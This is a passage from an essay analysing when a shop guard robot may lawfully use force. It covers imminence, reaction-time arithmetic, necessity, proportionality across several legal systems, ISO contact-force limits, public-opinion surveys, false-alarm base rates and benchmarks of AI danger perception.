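If imminence is only a stand-in for necessity, a forecast can in principle justify force, but a long-range forecast also leaves time for alternatives. A system that knows on Tuesday about an assault on Friday has three days to tell the police, warn the victim or ask the owner to ban the customer. George Fletcher, in FindLaw's *How Would the Bush Administration's Claims of Self-Defense*, writes that a man who kills a loan shark for threatening to kill him in two weeks will not win on self-defence, although he may if the loan shark is standing in his house pointing a gun at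 him. An Alaskan court took the same view of Ha, a fisherman whose workmate had attacked him and threatened to kill him. Ha went looking for the man the next morning and shot him in the back. The self-defence statute did not mention imminence, but the judges found the requirement in the code's definition of "force" and held that even a reasonable fear of future harm does not allow anyone to hunt down an enemy.

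The two readings differ when an attack is expected within minutes. Suppose the police are half an hour away and the software predicts with high confidence that a man near the door will attack when the shop empties. On the stand-in reading, the robot may restrain him now if nothing milder would work. On Ferzan's reading, it must wait until he does something aggressive, however accurate the forecast is. Much of what a predictor might rely on, such as a man's criminal record or the way he walks, therefore can't justify force on her reading, because neither is a step towards hitting anyone.

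Ferzan also shows that acting early means using force against more people who would never have attacked. Suppose the chance that a man will attack is 30% now, and a defence would succeed 70% of the time. Later the chance of attack rises to 70%, but a defence would succeed only 30% of the time. Acting now is better for the defender. But if the first estimate is right, 70 out of every 100 people whom defenders stopped at that point would never have attacked. Waiting reduces that to 30. A manufacturer would make this choice in advance, in the robot's settings, for every shop that buys it, whereas a human guard makes it once, by instinct and under pressure.

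Requiring an act before force begins is the safer rule for machines. Allhoff's cases depend on his stipulations that the threat is certain and that nothing else would help, but a shop robot can never be sure of either. A forecast is still useful because most precautions need no legal justification. The robot can move closer to the likely victim, alert the staff or greet the man at the door.

### Two and a half seconds

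At the scale of seconds, timing becomes arithmetic. Suppose an attacker is 4 metres from a customer and closing at 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. He arrives in 2.5 seconds. A defender who wants to step between them has to subtract the time he needs to react and the time he needs to move:

latest moment to commit = distance ÷ speed − reaction time − movement time

A human guard who needs 0.7 seconds to react and 0.8 seconds to step in must commit by 1.0 second. A robot that reacts in 0.2 seconds and moves equally fast can wait until 1.5 seconds. These figures and the two variations in the last rows are illustrative.

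| Defender | Reaction | Movement | Latest moment to commit | Attacker's distance then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human guard | 0.7 s | 0.8 s | 1.0 s | 2.4 m |
| Fast robot | 0.2 s | 0.8 s | 1.5 s | 1.6 m |
| Robot with slow legs | 0.2 s | 1.6 s | 0.7 s | 2.9 m |
| Robot that needs a remote operator's approval | 0.9 s | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 2.7 m |

The guard and the fast robot both start moving at 1.7 seconds, but the guard is acting on what he saw 0.7 seconds earlier, while the robot is using information from only 0.2 seconds earlier. In that extra half-second, the attacker might lower his arm, veer towards the till or turn out to be running up to greet his brother. The robot can also respond sooner if the attacker's behaviour changes after it has started moving. If he stops dead at 2.0 seconds, the robot can begin to halt at 2.2, but the guard will already have stepped in by the time he can respond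 at 2.7.

A fast robot should arguably have a later threshold than a human. If force is lawful only when waiting any longer would make the defence fail, a defender who can still wait should do so. A guard who commits at 1.0 second has acted as late as he could, but a fast robot that commits then could have spent another half second gathering evidence about the person it may be about to hurt.

Slow actuators (the motors that move the robot's limbs) reverse the argument. The robot in the example reacts half a second faster, so it loses its advantage once its step takes more than 1.3 seconds. If the step takes 1.6 seconds, the robot has to commit at 0.7 seconds, before the human guard would. Weak actuators can have the same effect. A strong guard who arrives late can still drag the attacker away, but a 35 kg humanoid probably cannot, so it may have to act before the first blow to be useful.

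Robinson's principle that a defender may act as early as effective defence requires would let a slow robot use force sooner than a fast one. Allowing for slowness is fair to a human, who did not choose his reflexes, but much less fair when a manufacturer chose cheap motors and a member of the public bears the risk of a premature shove. A shop should not gain a right to earlier force by buying a worse robot. If the robot cannot wait as long as a competent human guard would, it should sound the alarm and leave the intervention to someone else.

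### When machine speed takes time away

In the shop, a faster defender can watch for longer before acting. Lawyers who study autonomous weapons worry that speed will instead leave nobody time to think.

They start from anticipatory self-defence, which is force a state uses before an armed attack has struck it. The United Nations Charter preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about whether that wording allows a state to strike first. Those who think it does usually rely on the *Caroline* formula, which US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote after a British attack on Americans who were helping Canadian rebels. Under this formula, the need for force must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

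Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* applies this to weapons that select and attack targets without specific human authorisation, such as Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them. The article opens with the Soviet submarine B-59 on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when American warships were dropping practice depth charges to make it surface. The crew had been out of contact with Soviet command for two days, the temperature on board had reached 45°C, and the officers could fire nuclear torpedoes without further permission from Moscow. Vasili Arkhipov, the second-in-command, did not believe the Americans were attacking and refused to consent to a launch.

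Arkhipov needed time to reach that judgement, and a machine could have fired before he reached it. If one side's weapons can strike within a second, the other side has a reason to let its own weapons fire without human approval, and then both sides lose the time in which someone might notice a mistake. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, whom Leys quotes, warns that even a robot programmed to shoot only in self-defence could fire when humans wish it had not. Leys is more hopeful, and argues that with the right rules autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the law on starting wars and prevent unintended escalation.

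The last row of the table shows the same problem on a smaller scale. If a remote operator must approve the step, the operator's 0.7 seconds are added to the robot's 0.2, and the system has to commit at 0.8 seconds, earlier than a guard on the spot. A fast robot gains half a second, which is long enough for software to check a movement again but too short for a human to reconsider. Human approval is realistic for a threat that develops over minutes, but for one that develops within 2.5 seconds, people have to decide in advance by setting limits on what the robot may do.

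In other respects, a single shop robot is not much like a missile battery. The man with the raised arm moves no faster when the guard is a machine, so the robot keeps whatever time its speed gains. A state that waits may lose its ability to respond, whereas a shop robot that waits too long to protect itself suffers only minor damage. Leys considers letting swarms of autonomous weapons absorb a first blow, and the case for doing so is stronger with a shop robot, since nobody needs to start a fight to save it. The shop can also call the police, while a state's appeal to the Security Council may bring no action.

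The comparison is closer when the other party is also a machine. If two guard robots from different makers each treated the other's lunge as an attack on the person it was protecting, they could escalate the fight before anyone could switch them off.

### Ranking the options

Once defensive action may begin, necessity determines what the robot may do. The easiest way to apply this condition is to list everything the defender could do, including nothing, rank the options by how much harm each would cause, and rule out those that would not avert the threat. Only the least harmful remaining option is necessary, so if that option involves no force, force is unnecessary.

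Defensive options rarely work every time, so a shout that stops six attackers in ten cannot simply replace a shove that stops nine. A human defender does not have to accept much extra danger to spare his attacker, and a robot defending a customer should give the customer's safety the same weight. Extra danger to the robot itself is only a repair cost, which belongs near the mild end of the list.

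In version A of the shop example, the ranking matters only if the customer draws back his arms for a second shove. The robot can then stand firm, step back, ask him to stop or call an assistant. It loses nothing by stepping back, which will usually work, whatever the law says about when a human must retreat. Even with its back against the counter, the robot can lower itself to the floor, where a shove can hardly topple it. Pushing the customer away ranks well below all of these options, and kicking him ranks lower still. It is difficult to construct a realistic version A in which force ranks first.

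Version C is different because several of the mild options take too long. Suppose the man attacking the customer is the one in the timing example, 4 metres away with a knife. Phoning the police is harmless but will not help within 2.5 seconds. Shouting might help, and so might pulling the customer aside if the robot is close enough. The next options, in order of increasing force, are stepping between them, which is obstruction, holding the man's arm, pushing him over and hitting him.

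Each option has its own deadline. A shout is most useful at the start, when the man still has 4 metres in which to change his mind. The fast robot has 1.5 seconds to decide whether to step between them. After that, it can only pull him off or strike him, which is rougher and may come after the first wound. Waiting gives the robot more information but can remove the gentlest option that would have worked. The robot should therefore have a separate threshold for each option rather than a single one for "defence". It should shout and raise the alarm as soon as it sees the knife, since a mistaken shout hurts nobody. It should then watch until the last moment when stepping in would still work, and use anything rougher only if the man gets past.

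The robot has to rank its options again as the situation changes. If it pins the man against the counter, section 3.04 limits confinement much as the property rule does, so the robot must let go once it is safe to do so. Once the knife is on the floor and the customer is out of reach, letting go may be the least harmful option that still works.

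## Proportionality: how much harm a defence can justify

Ranking the options identifies the gentlest defence that would work, but even that defence can be too violent, as when only a stabbing would stop a flick on the ear. The moral philosopher Jeff McMahan explains in *Proportionate Defense* (2014) that necessity compares a defensive act with other ways of averting the same harm, while proportionality compares it with letting the harm happen. McMahan therefore thinks that a failure of proportionality may be worse than a failure of necessity. Someone who uses unnecessary force had a better defence available, whereas someone whose only effective defence is disproportionate is not permitted to defend himself at all. This restriction is less serious for the robot in version A of the shop example, because submitting to a shove would only leave it dented.

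"Letting the harm happen" needs a careful definition, because a person who doesn't defend will do something else instead. One proposal is to compare the defence with whatever the defender would otherwise have done. McMahan objects that if a state would have carried out a genocide had it not gone to war, almost any war would look proportionate by comparison. A robot manufacturer could make the same mistake by calling a shove proportionate because last year's software would have kicked. The shove should be compared with the robot standing still.

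The law of war has its own proportionality rule, which forbids attacks likely to cause civilian losses excessive in relation to the military advantage expected. Harm to enemy soldiers does not count under this rule, whereas in ordinary self-defence harm to the attacker usually matters most. (McMahan thinks that leaving soldiers out is a moral mistake even in war.) Confusing the two rules could affect how robots treat attackers. *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* (Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on robots that might protect people from violence, and borrows several military principles for deciding how a robot should intervene. It describes proportionality as a limit on "damage to other people or property", which seems to leave out the attacker. A robot built to that description would have to limit harm to bystanders, but not how severely it injured the attacker.

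### Where legal systems set the bar

The common-law rule roughly matches force to threat by reserving deadly force for the gravest threats. The force must be comparable to the seriousness of the threatened wrong, even if the injuries differ. Section 3.04 of the Model Penal Code, for example, also allows deadly force against kidnapping and rape, which do not always endanger the victim's life.

Suppose a man is punching a shop assistant, and the assistant fractures the man's skull with a metal stool. Under the common-law rule, a jury would ask whether the assistant reasonably feared serious injury. If the assistant faced only a few clumsy punches, hitting the man with the stool was probably excessive.

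Section 29 of the Czech Criminal Code is more favourable to the defender, ruling out self-defence only if the force was "obviously grossly disproportionate to the manner of the attack". Czech courts accept that a defender usually has to use more force than the attacker to succeed, and that someone carrying both pepper spray and a pistol need not try the spray first. In 2006 a private security guard chased two men he suspected of trying to steal scrap metal. They climbed a railway embankment and threw stones at him, and he fired ten shots, fatally wounding one of them. The trial court convicted the guard of murder and an appeal court reduced this to a lesser offence, but the Supreme Court acquitted him because the stones could have killed him.

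Sweden has a similarly worded formula, under which courts convict only if the force was "blatantly unjustifiable", but Swedish courts also consider what the defender was protecting. Killing a thief to stop him escaping with the goods is unlawful even if nothing else would stop him. For a robot guarding stock, what it is protecting is a better test than the manner of the attack, because the shop stands to lose the same phone whether the thief barges out or slips away.

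English law normally treats disproportionate force as unreasonable and therefore unlawful. Since 2013, however, householders who confront a trespasser automatically lose the defence only if their force was "grossly disproportionate". In 2016 the High Court considered the case of a householder who had put an intruder in a headlock and left him with severe brain damage. It held that the rule does not make all lesser force lawful, and that a jury must still decide whether the force was reasonable. The rule can also cover a shop if the owner lives in the same building and can reach the shop from inside, but it applies only to defending people, not stock.

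Words such as "manifestly", "blatantly" and "grossly" give defenders a margin for error, partly because frightened people cannot judge how much force they are using. Swedish law goes further and allows acquittal even for blatantly unjustifiable force if the defender could hardly have kept control of himself. None of this applies to a robot, because its manufacturer set its responses in advance.

Fairness is another reason for the margin. Somebody must bear the risk that the defender misjudges the force, and it is better for the attacker to bear it than the victim. This argument still works when a robot defends a customer, but it is weak when the robot defends itself, since using too little force then results in a repair bill. A machine guarding property should get no more than the common-law match, strictly applied, though one protecting a person could reasonably have a little more room.

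### The attacker and everyone else

All these formulas deal mainly with harm to the attacker. McMahan calls this *narrow* proportionality. In his account, a person who threatens unjustified harm forfeits part of his own right not to be harmed. He becomes *liable* to defensive harm up to a limit, and force beyond that limit is disproportionate in the narrow sense. The limit can be higher than the harm he threatens. For example, a victim may kill a torturer if that is the only way to stop him, although death may be worse than the torture.

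The limit is lower for someone who is only partly responsible for the threat, such as the deluded man with the bottle in the bar example. But McMahan argues that a defender may go beyond what the attacker is liable to if the harm averted is great enough to make the extra injury clearly the lesser evil. A robot would find it hard to judge how responsible an attacker is, because it has little chance of telling from a camera image whether he is cruel, drunk or psychotic.

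*Wide* proportionality concerns people who are not liable to any harm, such as the other customers. They have not forfeited their right not to be harmed, so a defender may injure them only to prevent *substantially* greater harm to somebody else. A defence that fails this test is impermissible, however guilty the attacker is.

The distinction also means that the least harmful defence is not always the right one. In McMahan's *The Limits of Self-Defense* (2016), a woman can save her life either by breaking her attacker's arm or by a method that breaks a bystander's finger. She should break the arm, even though it is the greater injury. A defender should sometimes even accept a less reliable defence to spare bystanders. Suppose a rescuer can save 100 people from ten murderers either by killing all ten, which has a 99% chance of success, or by killing just one, which is certain to work but also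 kills two bystanders. McMahan thinks the rescuer should kill all ten and accept the 1% risk of failure.

McMahan thinks, however, that a victim who can either kill her attacker or give a bystander a painful bruise should bruise the bystander. So a robot that never harms bystanders will sometimes choose wrongly. A robot that simply minimises total injury will also sometimes choose wrongly, because a bystander's injury has to count for more than the same injury to the attacker, though nobody has worked out how much more.

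A heavy robot makes wide proportionality difficult because much of the harm it can do is to bystanders. On a busy Saturday, the robot in version C might knock over a pensioner as it lunges at the attacker, or push the attacker into a pram. A human guard poses less risk to bystanders, even though he probably weighs twice as much as the 35 kg robot, because he is softer, can feel whom he is brushing against, and is much less likely to fall over.

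Better balance would help. One design question in *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* is whether only robots that are hard to topple should defend people, which could mean short, heavy machines with a wide base. Such a robot would fall on fewer people but would hit harder when it did strike someone. A charging robot may also frighten people who don't know whom it is defending. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) analyses how a person may lawfully use force against a robot that appears threatening, even when both have behaved reasonably. A robot that defends someone in a crowd could therefore end up in a second fight, with bystanders who mistake it for a threat.

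### What contact limits measure

Engineers already have numerical limits for how hard a robot may touch a person. The best known come from ISO/TS 15066, a specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016 and later incorporated into ISO 10218-2:2025, its safety standard for industrial robot applications. These limits apply to robots that share a workspace with people and might bump into them.

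The specification treats clamping, in which the robot traps a body part against something, separately from a brief impact, after which the body part can recoil. It limits both force and pressure, since a padded elbow and a sharp edge can push equally hard with very different results. The pressure limits draw on an experiment at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 29 points of the body in 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The force limits for some body regions in the 2016 text are:

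| Body region | Clamping | Brief impact |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | no allowance |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | no allowance |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 N | 320 N |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 440 N |

A force of 140 N is about the weight of a 14 kg suitcase. Designers must prevent contact with the head wherever reasonably practicable.

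The limits in the table are for unintended contact between a robot doing its job and a worker who knows it is there, so they don't establish that a guard robot can safely push people in the chest with up to 140 N. Deliberately pushing a customer without consent or justification is a battery even at 20 N.

The limits also cover only the contact itself, and the worst injury from a push often comes from hitting the floor. If a 75 kg man is standing upright with his heels about 10 cm behind his centre of gravity, a steady push of roughly 60 N at a height of 1.2 metres will tip him backwards unless he takes a step. That is less than half the limit for the chest. A G1 could probably push that hard, since each of its arms can carry about 3 to 5 kg, or 30 to 50 N, according to Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026). A head falling freely from 1.6 metres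 hits the floor at about 20 km/h, so a push that complies with the table can still kill somebody.

The limits also do not cap the force that may be used in defence. Dragging a man with a knife off a customer may well take more than 140 N, and that force is proportionate if it saves the customer's life.

The limits are more useful for bystanders. Contact that would barely hurt a healthy adult is a sensible working definition of harm too slight to rule out a rescue. Unfortunately, a humanoid in a hurry will exceed it. The specification models a collision as two masses with a spring between them:

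peak force = speed × √(reduced mass × stiffness)

The reduced mass is the product of the two masses divided by their sum. For an adult's chest, the model uses a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. If a 35 kg robot moves as one rigid body, the reduced mass is about 19 kg, and the robot reaches the 280 N limit at 0.41 metres per second, a very slow walking pace. The fast robot in the timing example had 0.8 seconds to step between the attacker and the customer. To cover one metre in that time, it would have to average 1.25 metres per second, and at that speed it would hit a bystander with about 850 N, three times the limit. A real humanoid has joints that give way, so the true force should be lower, but it would have to be about two-thirds lower to meet the limit.

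The force rises only to about 1,000 N with the 70 kg H2, because the person recoils. Weight matters more if the robot falls. A toppling G1 releases about 190 joules and a toppling H2 about 550, while an impact at the chest limit involves less than 2 joules. These estimates are for adults, and a child would fare worse.

### A robot's price and a customer's wrist

The G1's base price is about $13,500, according to Humanoid.guide. In version A, a customer has shoved a robot of this kind and draws back his arms to do it again. Assume, though it is very unlikely, that the robot's mildest option is to shove him away. He might stumble back unhurt, but he might also hit his head or break his wrist trying to catch himself.

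The price overstates what is at stake, since a shove rarely destroys a robot. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the second shove has a one in five chance of causing damage that costs $2,000 to repair, so the shop's expected loss is $400. Suppose also that shoving the customer has a one in fifty chance of breaking his wrist, with $15,000 in treatment and lost wages, so the expected cost is $300. By this calculation, the robot should shove the customer because doing so saves $100 on average.

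The trouble with this calculation is that the risk the robot may impose on the customer rises and falls with the robot's price. Suppose the shop buys a better robot, an H2, at more than twice the price. If repairs cost proportionately more, the expected loss rises to nearly $900, and the robot may now run almost a 6% risk of breaking the customer's wrist, although he is the same man giving the same shove.

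The sum also leaves out who bears each loss. The customer suffers a broken wrist so that the shop can keep $400. If he damages the robot, the shop can claim the repair cost from him and end up roughly where it started. Money can pay for his plaster cast, but it can't give him the use of his hand while the wrist heals, or reverse a serious brain injury.

Averaging also obscures the worst outcome. If one shove in 100,000 kills somebody, and we value a life at $10 million, the risk of death adds only $100 to the expected harm to the customer. Slightly more expected damage to the robot would outweigh that. The law, however, bans deadly force in defence of goods alone, whatever they are worth.

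Still, the law does allow people to risk some bodily harm to protect property. A shop assistant may pull a phone out of a thief's hand, even though he could sprain the thief's finger. A reasonable way to reconcile this with the ban on deadly force is to compare kinds of harm before amounts. Property can justify force whose foreseeable results are minor and brief, and within that limit, saving a laptop justifies more force than saving a charging cable. Force with worse foreseeable results, such as shoving a man over on a hard floor, is not justified however valuable the goods are.

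Version A gets easier once the assumption about milder options goes. McMahan suggests a method for choosing between two defences: treat the one that does less harm as the default, and ask whether the extra harm of the other would be proportionate to what it adds. Here the default is stepping back, at the risk of a scuffed casing if the customer catches the robot anyway. The shove would then have to be a proportionate way of preventing a scuff, and it obviously isn't. (Whether the robot has interests of its own that might add to its side is a separate question.)

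The comparison is much simpler in version C because there is bodily harm on both sides. If the man has a knife, the customer may die, so a broken wrist or a dangerous fall is well within what the attacker is liable to, provided that nothing gentler would work. The robot's price hardly matters. If the man is only slapping the customer, the robot may hold his arm or push between them, but throwing him to the floor would be disproportionate because it would risk fracturing his skull to prevent a minor injury.

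Bystanders can change the answer in version C. Suppose the robot has a 10% chance of knocking over an elderly woman and breaking her hip on its way to the attacker. That risk is probably acceptable if the robot is trying to stop a likely stabbing, but it is far too high if the robot is trying to stop a slap.

### What people accept

Two surveys have measured public opinion on robots using force to defend other people. *Robot Self-defense* (Duarte, Shiomi and colleagues, 2022) examined opinion in Japan and concluded, in the words of its subtitle, that "Robots Can Use Force on Human Attackers to Defend Victims". The study varied the kind of defender and the degree of force. The same team (Cooney and colleagues) then extended it to the United States, using the same videos.

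Participants watched eight animations, each eight seconds long, in random order. In each one, an attacker targets a victim and a defender arrives to stop the attack. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that they could accept the defender's actions.

| Defender | Attacker | Attack | Defence | More accepting country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | Non-lethal | Push | US |
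| Humanoid | Human | Non-lethal | Push | US |
| Driverless car | Human | Non-lethal | Push | US |
| Human | Humanoid | Non-lethal | Push | No significant difference |
| Humanoid | Humanoid | Non-lethal | Push | No significant difference |
| Humanoid | Human | Lethal | Firearm | US |
| Humanoid | Human | Lethal | Push | Japan |
| Humanoid | Human | Lethal | Disarming | Japan |

Participants were fairly tolerant, and the average rating fell below neutral only for the driverless car in Japan. In both countries, a humanoid that used a gun against a lethal attack scored lower than one that pushed or disarmed the same attacker, but still not below neutral. Japanese participants preferred a human defender to a humanoid, while Americans showed no significant preference.

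The researchers reported effect sizes as partial eta squared, roughly the share of variation in ratings that a factor explains once other effects are set aside. The choice of video had a large effect by the usual conventions (0.170). The effect of country was close to zero (0.007) and just missed statistical significance. The interaction between video and country was 0.073, so participants in the two countries differed much more in which defences they liked than in how much they liked defence overall.

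The most useful comparison for proportionality is between the two videos in which a humanoid pushes a human attacker, because the defence is the same but only one of the attacks is lethal. If people care about proportion, they should accept the push more readily against the lethal attack. The Japanese participants did, but the Americans showed no significant difference, perhaps because they already found the push acceptable against the non-lethal attack.

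The low score for the gun is harder to interpret. Deadly force against a deadly attack passes the common-law test, so participants may have been applying something like necessity, because they had seen other videos in which a push was enough. They may also dislike guns, or robots with guns. No video showed a human defender with a gun, so the study cannot separate these explanations. The car's low score is also hard to interpret, because the study classed its force as non-lethal and equal to the humanoid's, but a push from a car looks more dangerous.

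The samples also have weaknesses. Cooney and colleagues recruited 304 people in Japan through an agency and 307 in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About half of the Japanese participants were women, compared with fewer than a third of the Americans. The researchers note that men tend to be more favourable to firearms and the use of force, so this imbalance could explain part of the American tolerance of the armed robot.

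They also discarded incomplete answers and anyone who gave the same rating throughout, which left 299 Japanese participants but only 249 Americans. Excluding people who give identical ratings is a standard way to remove those who click without reading, but it also removes anyone who sincerely objects to every defence shown and answers 1 eight times. The study may therefore overstate public acceptance, especially in the United States.

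A survey like this can show what people will tolerate in a cartoon where the attacker is obvious, the robot always succeeds, no bystanders get in the way, and nobody is guarding a phone. The survey also deliberately excluded robots that defend only themselves, because a robot can be repaired or replaced, so its ratings can't be used to justify a shove in version A.

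## Reasonable belief: sensors, false alarms and mistaken force

The survey's animations made it obvious who was attacking whom. In a real shop, a guard has to work that out from a few seconds of movement and will sometimes get it wrong. The English case of *R v Williams (Gladstone)* (1983) is close to version C of the shop example, with a human in the robot's place. A man named Mason saw a youth rob a woman, caught him and knocked him to the ground. Williams, who had seen only the end of this, thought Mason was assaulting the youth and punched Mason in the face. The Court of Appeal quashed Williams's conviction because the trial judge had told the jury that his mistake had to be reasonable, when it only had to be honest.

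### Honest mistakes and reasonable ones

Williams benefited from the *subjective* version of the reasonable-belief condition, under which a court judges the defender on the facts as he honestly believed them. An odd belief counts against him only because the jury may doubt that he really held it. The Model Penal Code also starts from what the defender believes, but section 3.09 adds that someone who formed the belief recklessly or negligently can still be guilty of a crime for which recklessness or negligence is enough. A man who kills because of a careless mistake might therefore escape a murder conviction but not one for negligent homicide.

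Most American states use an *objective* version, which requires good grounds for the belief. In 1984 Bernhard Goetz shot four young men on a New York subway train after one of them told him to hand over five dollars. New York's highest court held in *People v. Goetz* (1986) that sincere fear was not enough, although the jury could consider his situation and past experiences. The jury later acquitted him of everything except a firearms offence. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* explains that a defender does not need proof, and that a history of abuse or a threat made moments earlier can make a belief reasonable even if an outsider would not share it.

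The subjective version does not work for a robot. Honesty is a useful test for humans because they can lie about what they thought they saw. But if a robot's software gives a score of 0.83 for "assault" and that score counts as the robot's belief, the belief is always honest. Every mistake would then be forgivable, however bad the detector was.

Under the objective version, the test is what an ordinary person would have believed in the defender's position, but a robot's abilities differ too much from a person's for this to work well. A robot may register a change in an attacker's path within a fifth of a second and still miss what any child would understand, such as that two brothers laughing while they wrestle are playing. If it uses force against someone with a "gun" that its thermal camera showed was a warm sausage roll, it should not escape criticism just because a human would have been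 fooled. Goetz did not chohis past experiences, but a manufacturer selects a robot's training data, so a robot trained on footage of violent shops should not get more latitude than one trained on footage of quiet ones.

### What could replace belief

One possible standard is a "reasonable robot" test, which would compare a robot's conclusion with the one a competently built robot of the same kind would have reached from the same sensor data. American courts already judge police force from the perspective of a reasonable officer. Investigators could apply the robot test directly by running the recordings through rival systems, whereas they could not rerun Goetz's encounter with other passengers in his place. But if every guard robot on the market mistook a hug for a stranglehold, the mistake would count as reasonable. The test therefore also needs a minimum standard, such as the performance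 of a competent human guard.

Another candidate is the belief of the owner or designer, which is roughly how the law treats protective devices. Gless, Silverman and Weigend argue for a similar approach to criminal negligence. They reason that anyone who lets a self-teaching robot mix with people can foresee that it might get out of control, and that this alone could make the person liable. But because many robots are useful, the three scholars would hold operators liable only if they fail to take reasonable measures to control the risks. An absent owner, though, can only have a belief about how often her robot misjudges people.

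That suggests making the error rate itself the standard. A regulator could forbid a robot to use force unless its maker had shown that its error rate was below a fixed limit. This standard is the easiest of the candidates to check in advance, but it does little for a person the robot wrongly hits. The limit is best used to decide whether a robot may use force at all, and the comparison with other robots and human guards to judge particular incidents afterwards.

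The regulator's choice of error rate also matters a great deal. A manufacturer will probably advertise the *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of harmless encounters that set off an alarm. The people in the shop should care more about the share of alarms that are false, which can be high even when the false-alarm rate is very low.

### A thousand false alarms

Suppose a shop robot has 100,000 encounters with people, ten of which are real attacks. If its detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless encounters, it will catch about ten attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 100 will be real.

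Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, after the underlying frequency of whatever the detector is looking for. Attacks are so rare that even a small error rate among harmless customers produces far more alarms than the attackers do. Improving the detector's ability to catch attacks hardly helps, since a perfect score would add only a tenth of an attack. Reducing the false-alarm rate makes the difference:

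| False-alarm rate | Real attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 9.9 | 1 | 91% |

If the shop has 300 customers a day, 100,000 encounters take about eleven months. The 1% detector would raise about three false alarms a day and catch one real attack a month. The 0.01% detector would raise a false alarm on only about ten innocent people in the whole eleven months, but if 10,000 shops installed the same robot, it would do so on about 100,000 people over the same period.

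The share of a detector's alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are where it is used. In a venue where one encounter in 100 was an attack, half of the 1% detector's alarms would be real. On a test set in which half the clips showed attacks, 99 in 100 would be. A manufacturer could truthfully report the test-set figure and sell the robot to a quiet bookshop, where attacks are so rare that nearly all its alarms would be false.

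If the robot applied a second, equally good but independent test to everyone who set off the 1% detector, the 1,000 false alarms would fall to about ten, and half of the remaining alarms would be real. Independence is hard to achieve, however. A detector that misreads horseplay as a fight in one camera frame is likely to misread it again in a frame taken half a second later. A microphone would be more useful than a second frame because it could pick up laughter.

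Proving that a detector is good enough also takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, a tester needs about 30,000 harmless encounters with no false alarms. In the shop, that would take 100 days, during which the robot could watch people but not touch them. The test should arguably be repeated after any major software update.

### When to act on an alarm

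Whether a 50% chance of a real attack is enough depends on what the robot will do about it. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real. Let *B* be the net good that the robot does by using force against a real threat, and *C* the harm it does by using the same force on an innocent person. Using force does more good than harm on average if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. Rearranging this gives a threshold:

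act only if *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If wrongly striking an innocent person is as bad as stopping an attack is good, then *C* = *B* and the threshold is 50%. If it is ten times as bad, then *C* = 10*B* and the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. The 1% detector falls far short of both thresholds. The 0.01% detector falls just short of the 50% threshold and the 0.001% detector just short of the 91% threshold, although the figures match when rounded.

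*B* has to be the extra good that force does compared with the next best option. If a shout would have stopped the attacker anyway, hitting him adds little or nothing, so the threshold is close to 100%. *B* is also tiny when the robot is protecting only its own casing. For a shout, *C* is very small because a mistaken one merely embarrasses somebody. If a useful shout does 200 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, the threshold is about 0.5%, so even the 1% detector justifies shouting. This is why each defensive option gets its own threshold.

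An uncomfortable result of the formula in version C is that it permits force even when an attack is unlikely. Suppose the robot can stop a stabbing by shoving the attacker, and a mistaken shove causes only a twentieth as much harm as a successful one prevents. The threshold is then about 5%, and the 0.1% detector passes because 9% of its alarms are correct. The robot would shove about 100 innocent people to stop ten stabbings. That may prevent more harm than it causes, but someone who thinks there is a 9% chance of an attack does not *believe*, in any ordinary sense, that one is happening.

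A defender can sometimes act on odds like these. If a robber points a gun that has only a one in ten chance of being real, few people would blame the victim for fighting back. But the robber created that risk by pointing the gun, whereas most of the 100 people in the shop were only waving or hugging a friend. The law should therefore allow force against a person only if the formula is satisfied and an attack is more likely than not. Shouting and calling the staff need only satisfy the formula.

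The formula also doesn't account for who suffers the mistakes. An average false-alarm rate of 0.01% could conceal a much higher rate for people whose movements are unusual, such as a man with a severe tic or a woman arguing in sign language. A regulator should set the limit for each such group as well as for customers overall. The formula also works only if *p* is a real probability. A neural network's score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of an attack only if somebody has checked that about nine in ten such alarms were real in places like this shop.

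### How well current models judge danger

The best-known tests of whether AI can recognise physical danger come from Google DeepMind. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced *ASIMOV*, a test of whether models understand which situations and actions are unsafe. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, September 2025) introduced a second version, which turns real hospital injury reports into written scenarios and short generated videos. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

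On text, the leading models of the time (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) picked the most likely injury from four choices 92.3% of the time on average. With video, Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy was 27% lower and GPT-5's was 40% lower. The researchers also asked for the last moment at which a humanoid could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within about 0.75 seconds on average, and within half a second in 56% of videos. That is impressive for a general-purpose model, but the average error is larger than the half-second advantage the fast robot had over a human guard in the earlier timing example.

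Smaller models generally did worse, which matters because a robot with 2.5 seconds to respond may have to rely on a model small enough to run on board. The test also has just 287 videos, so even a perfect score could show only that the error rate was below about 1%.

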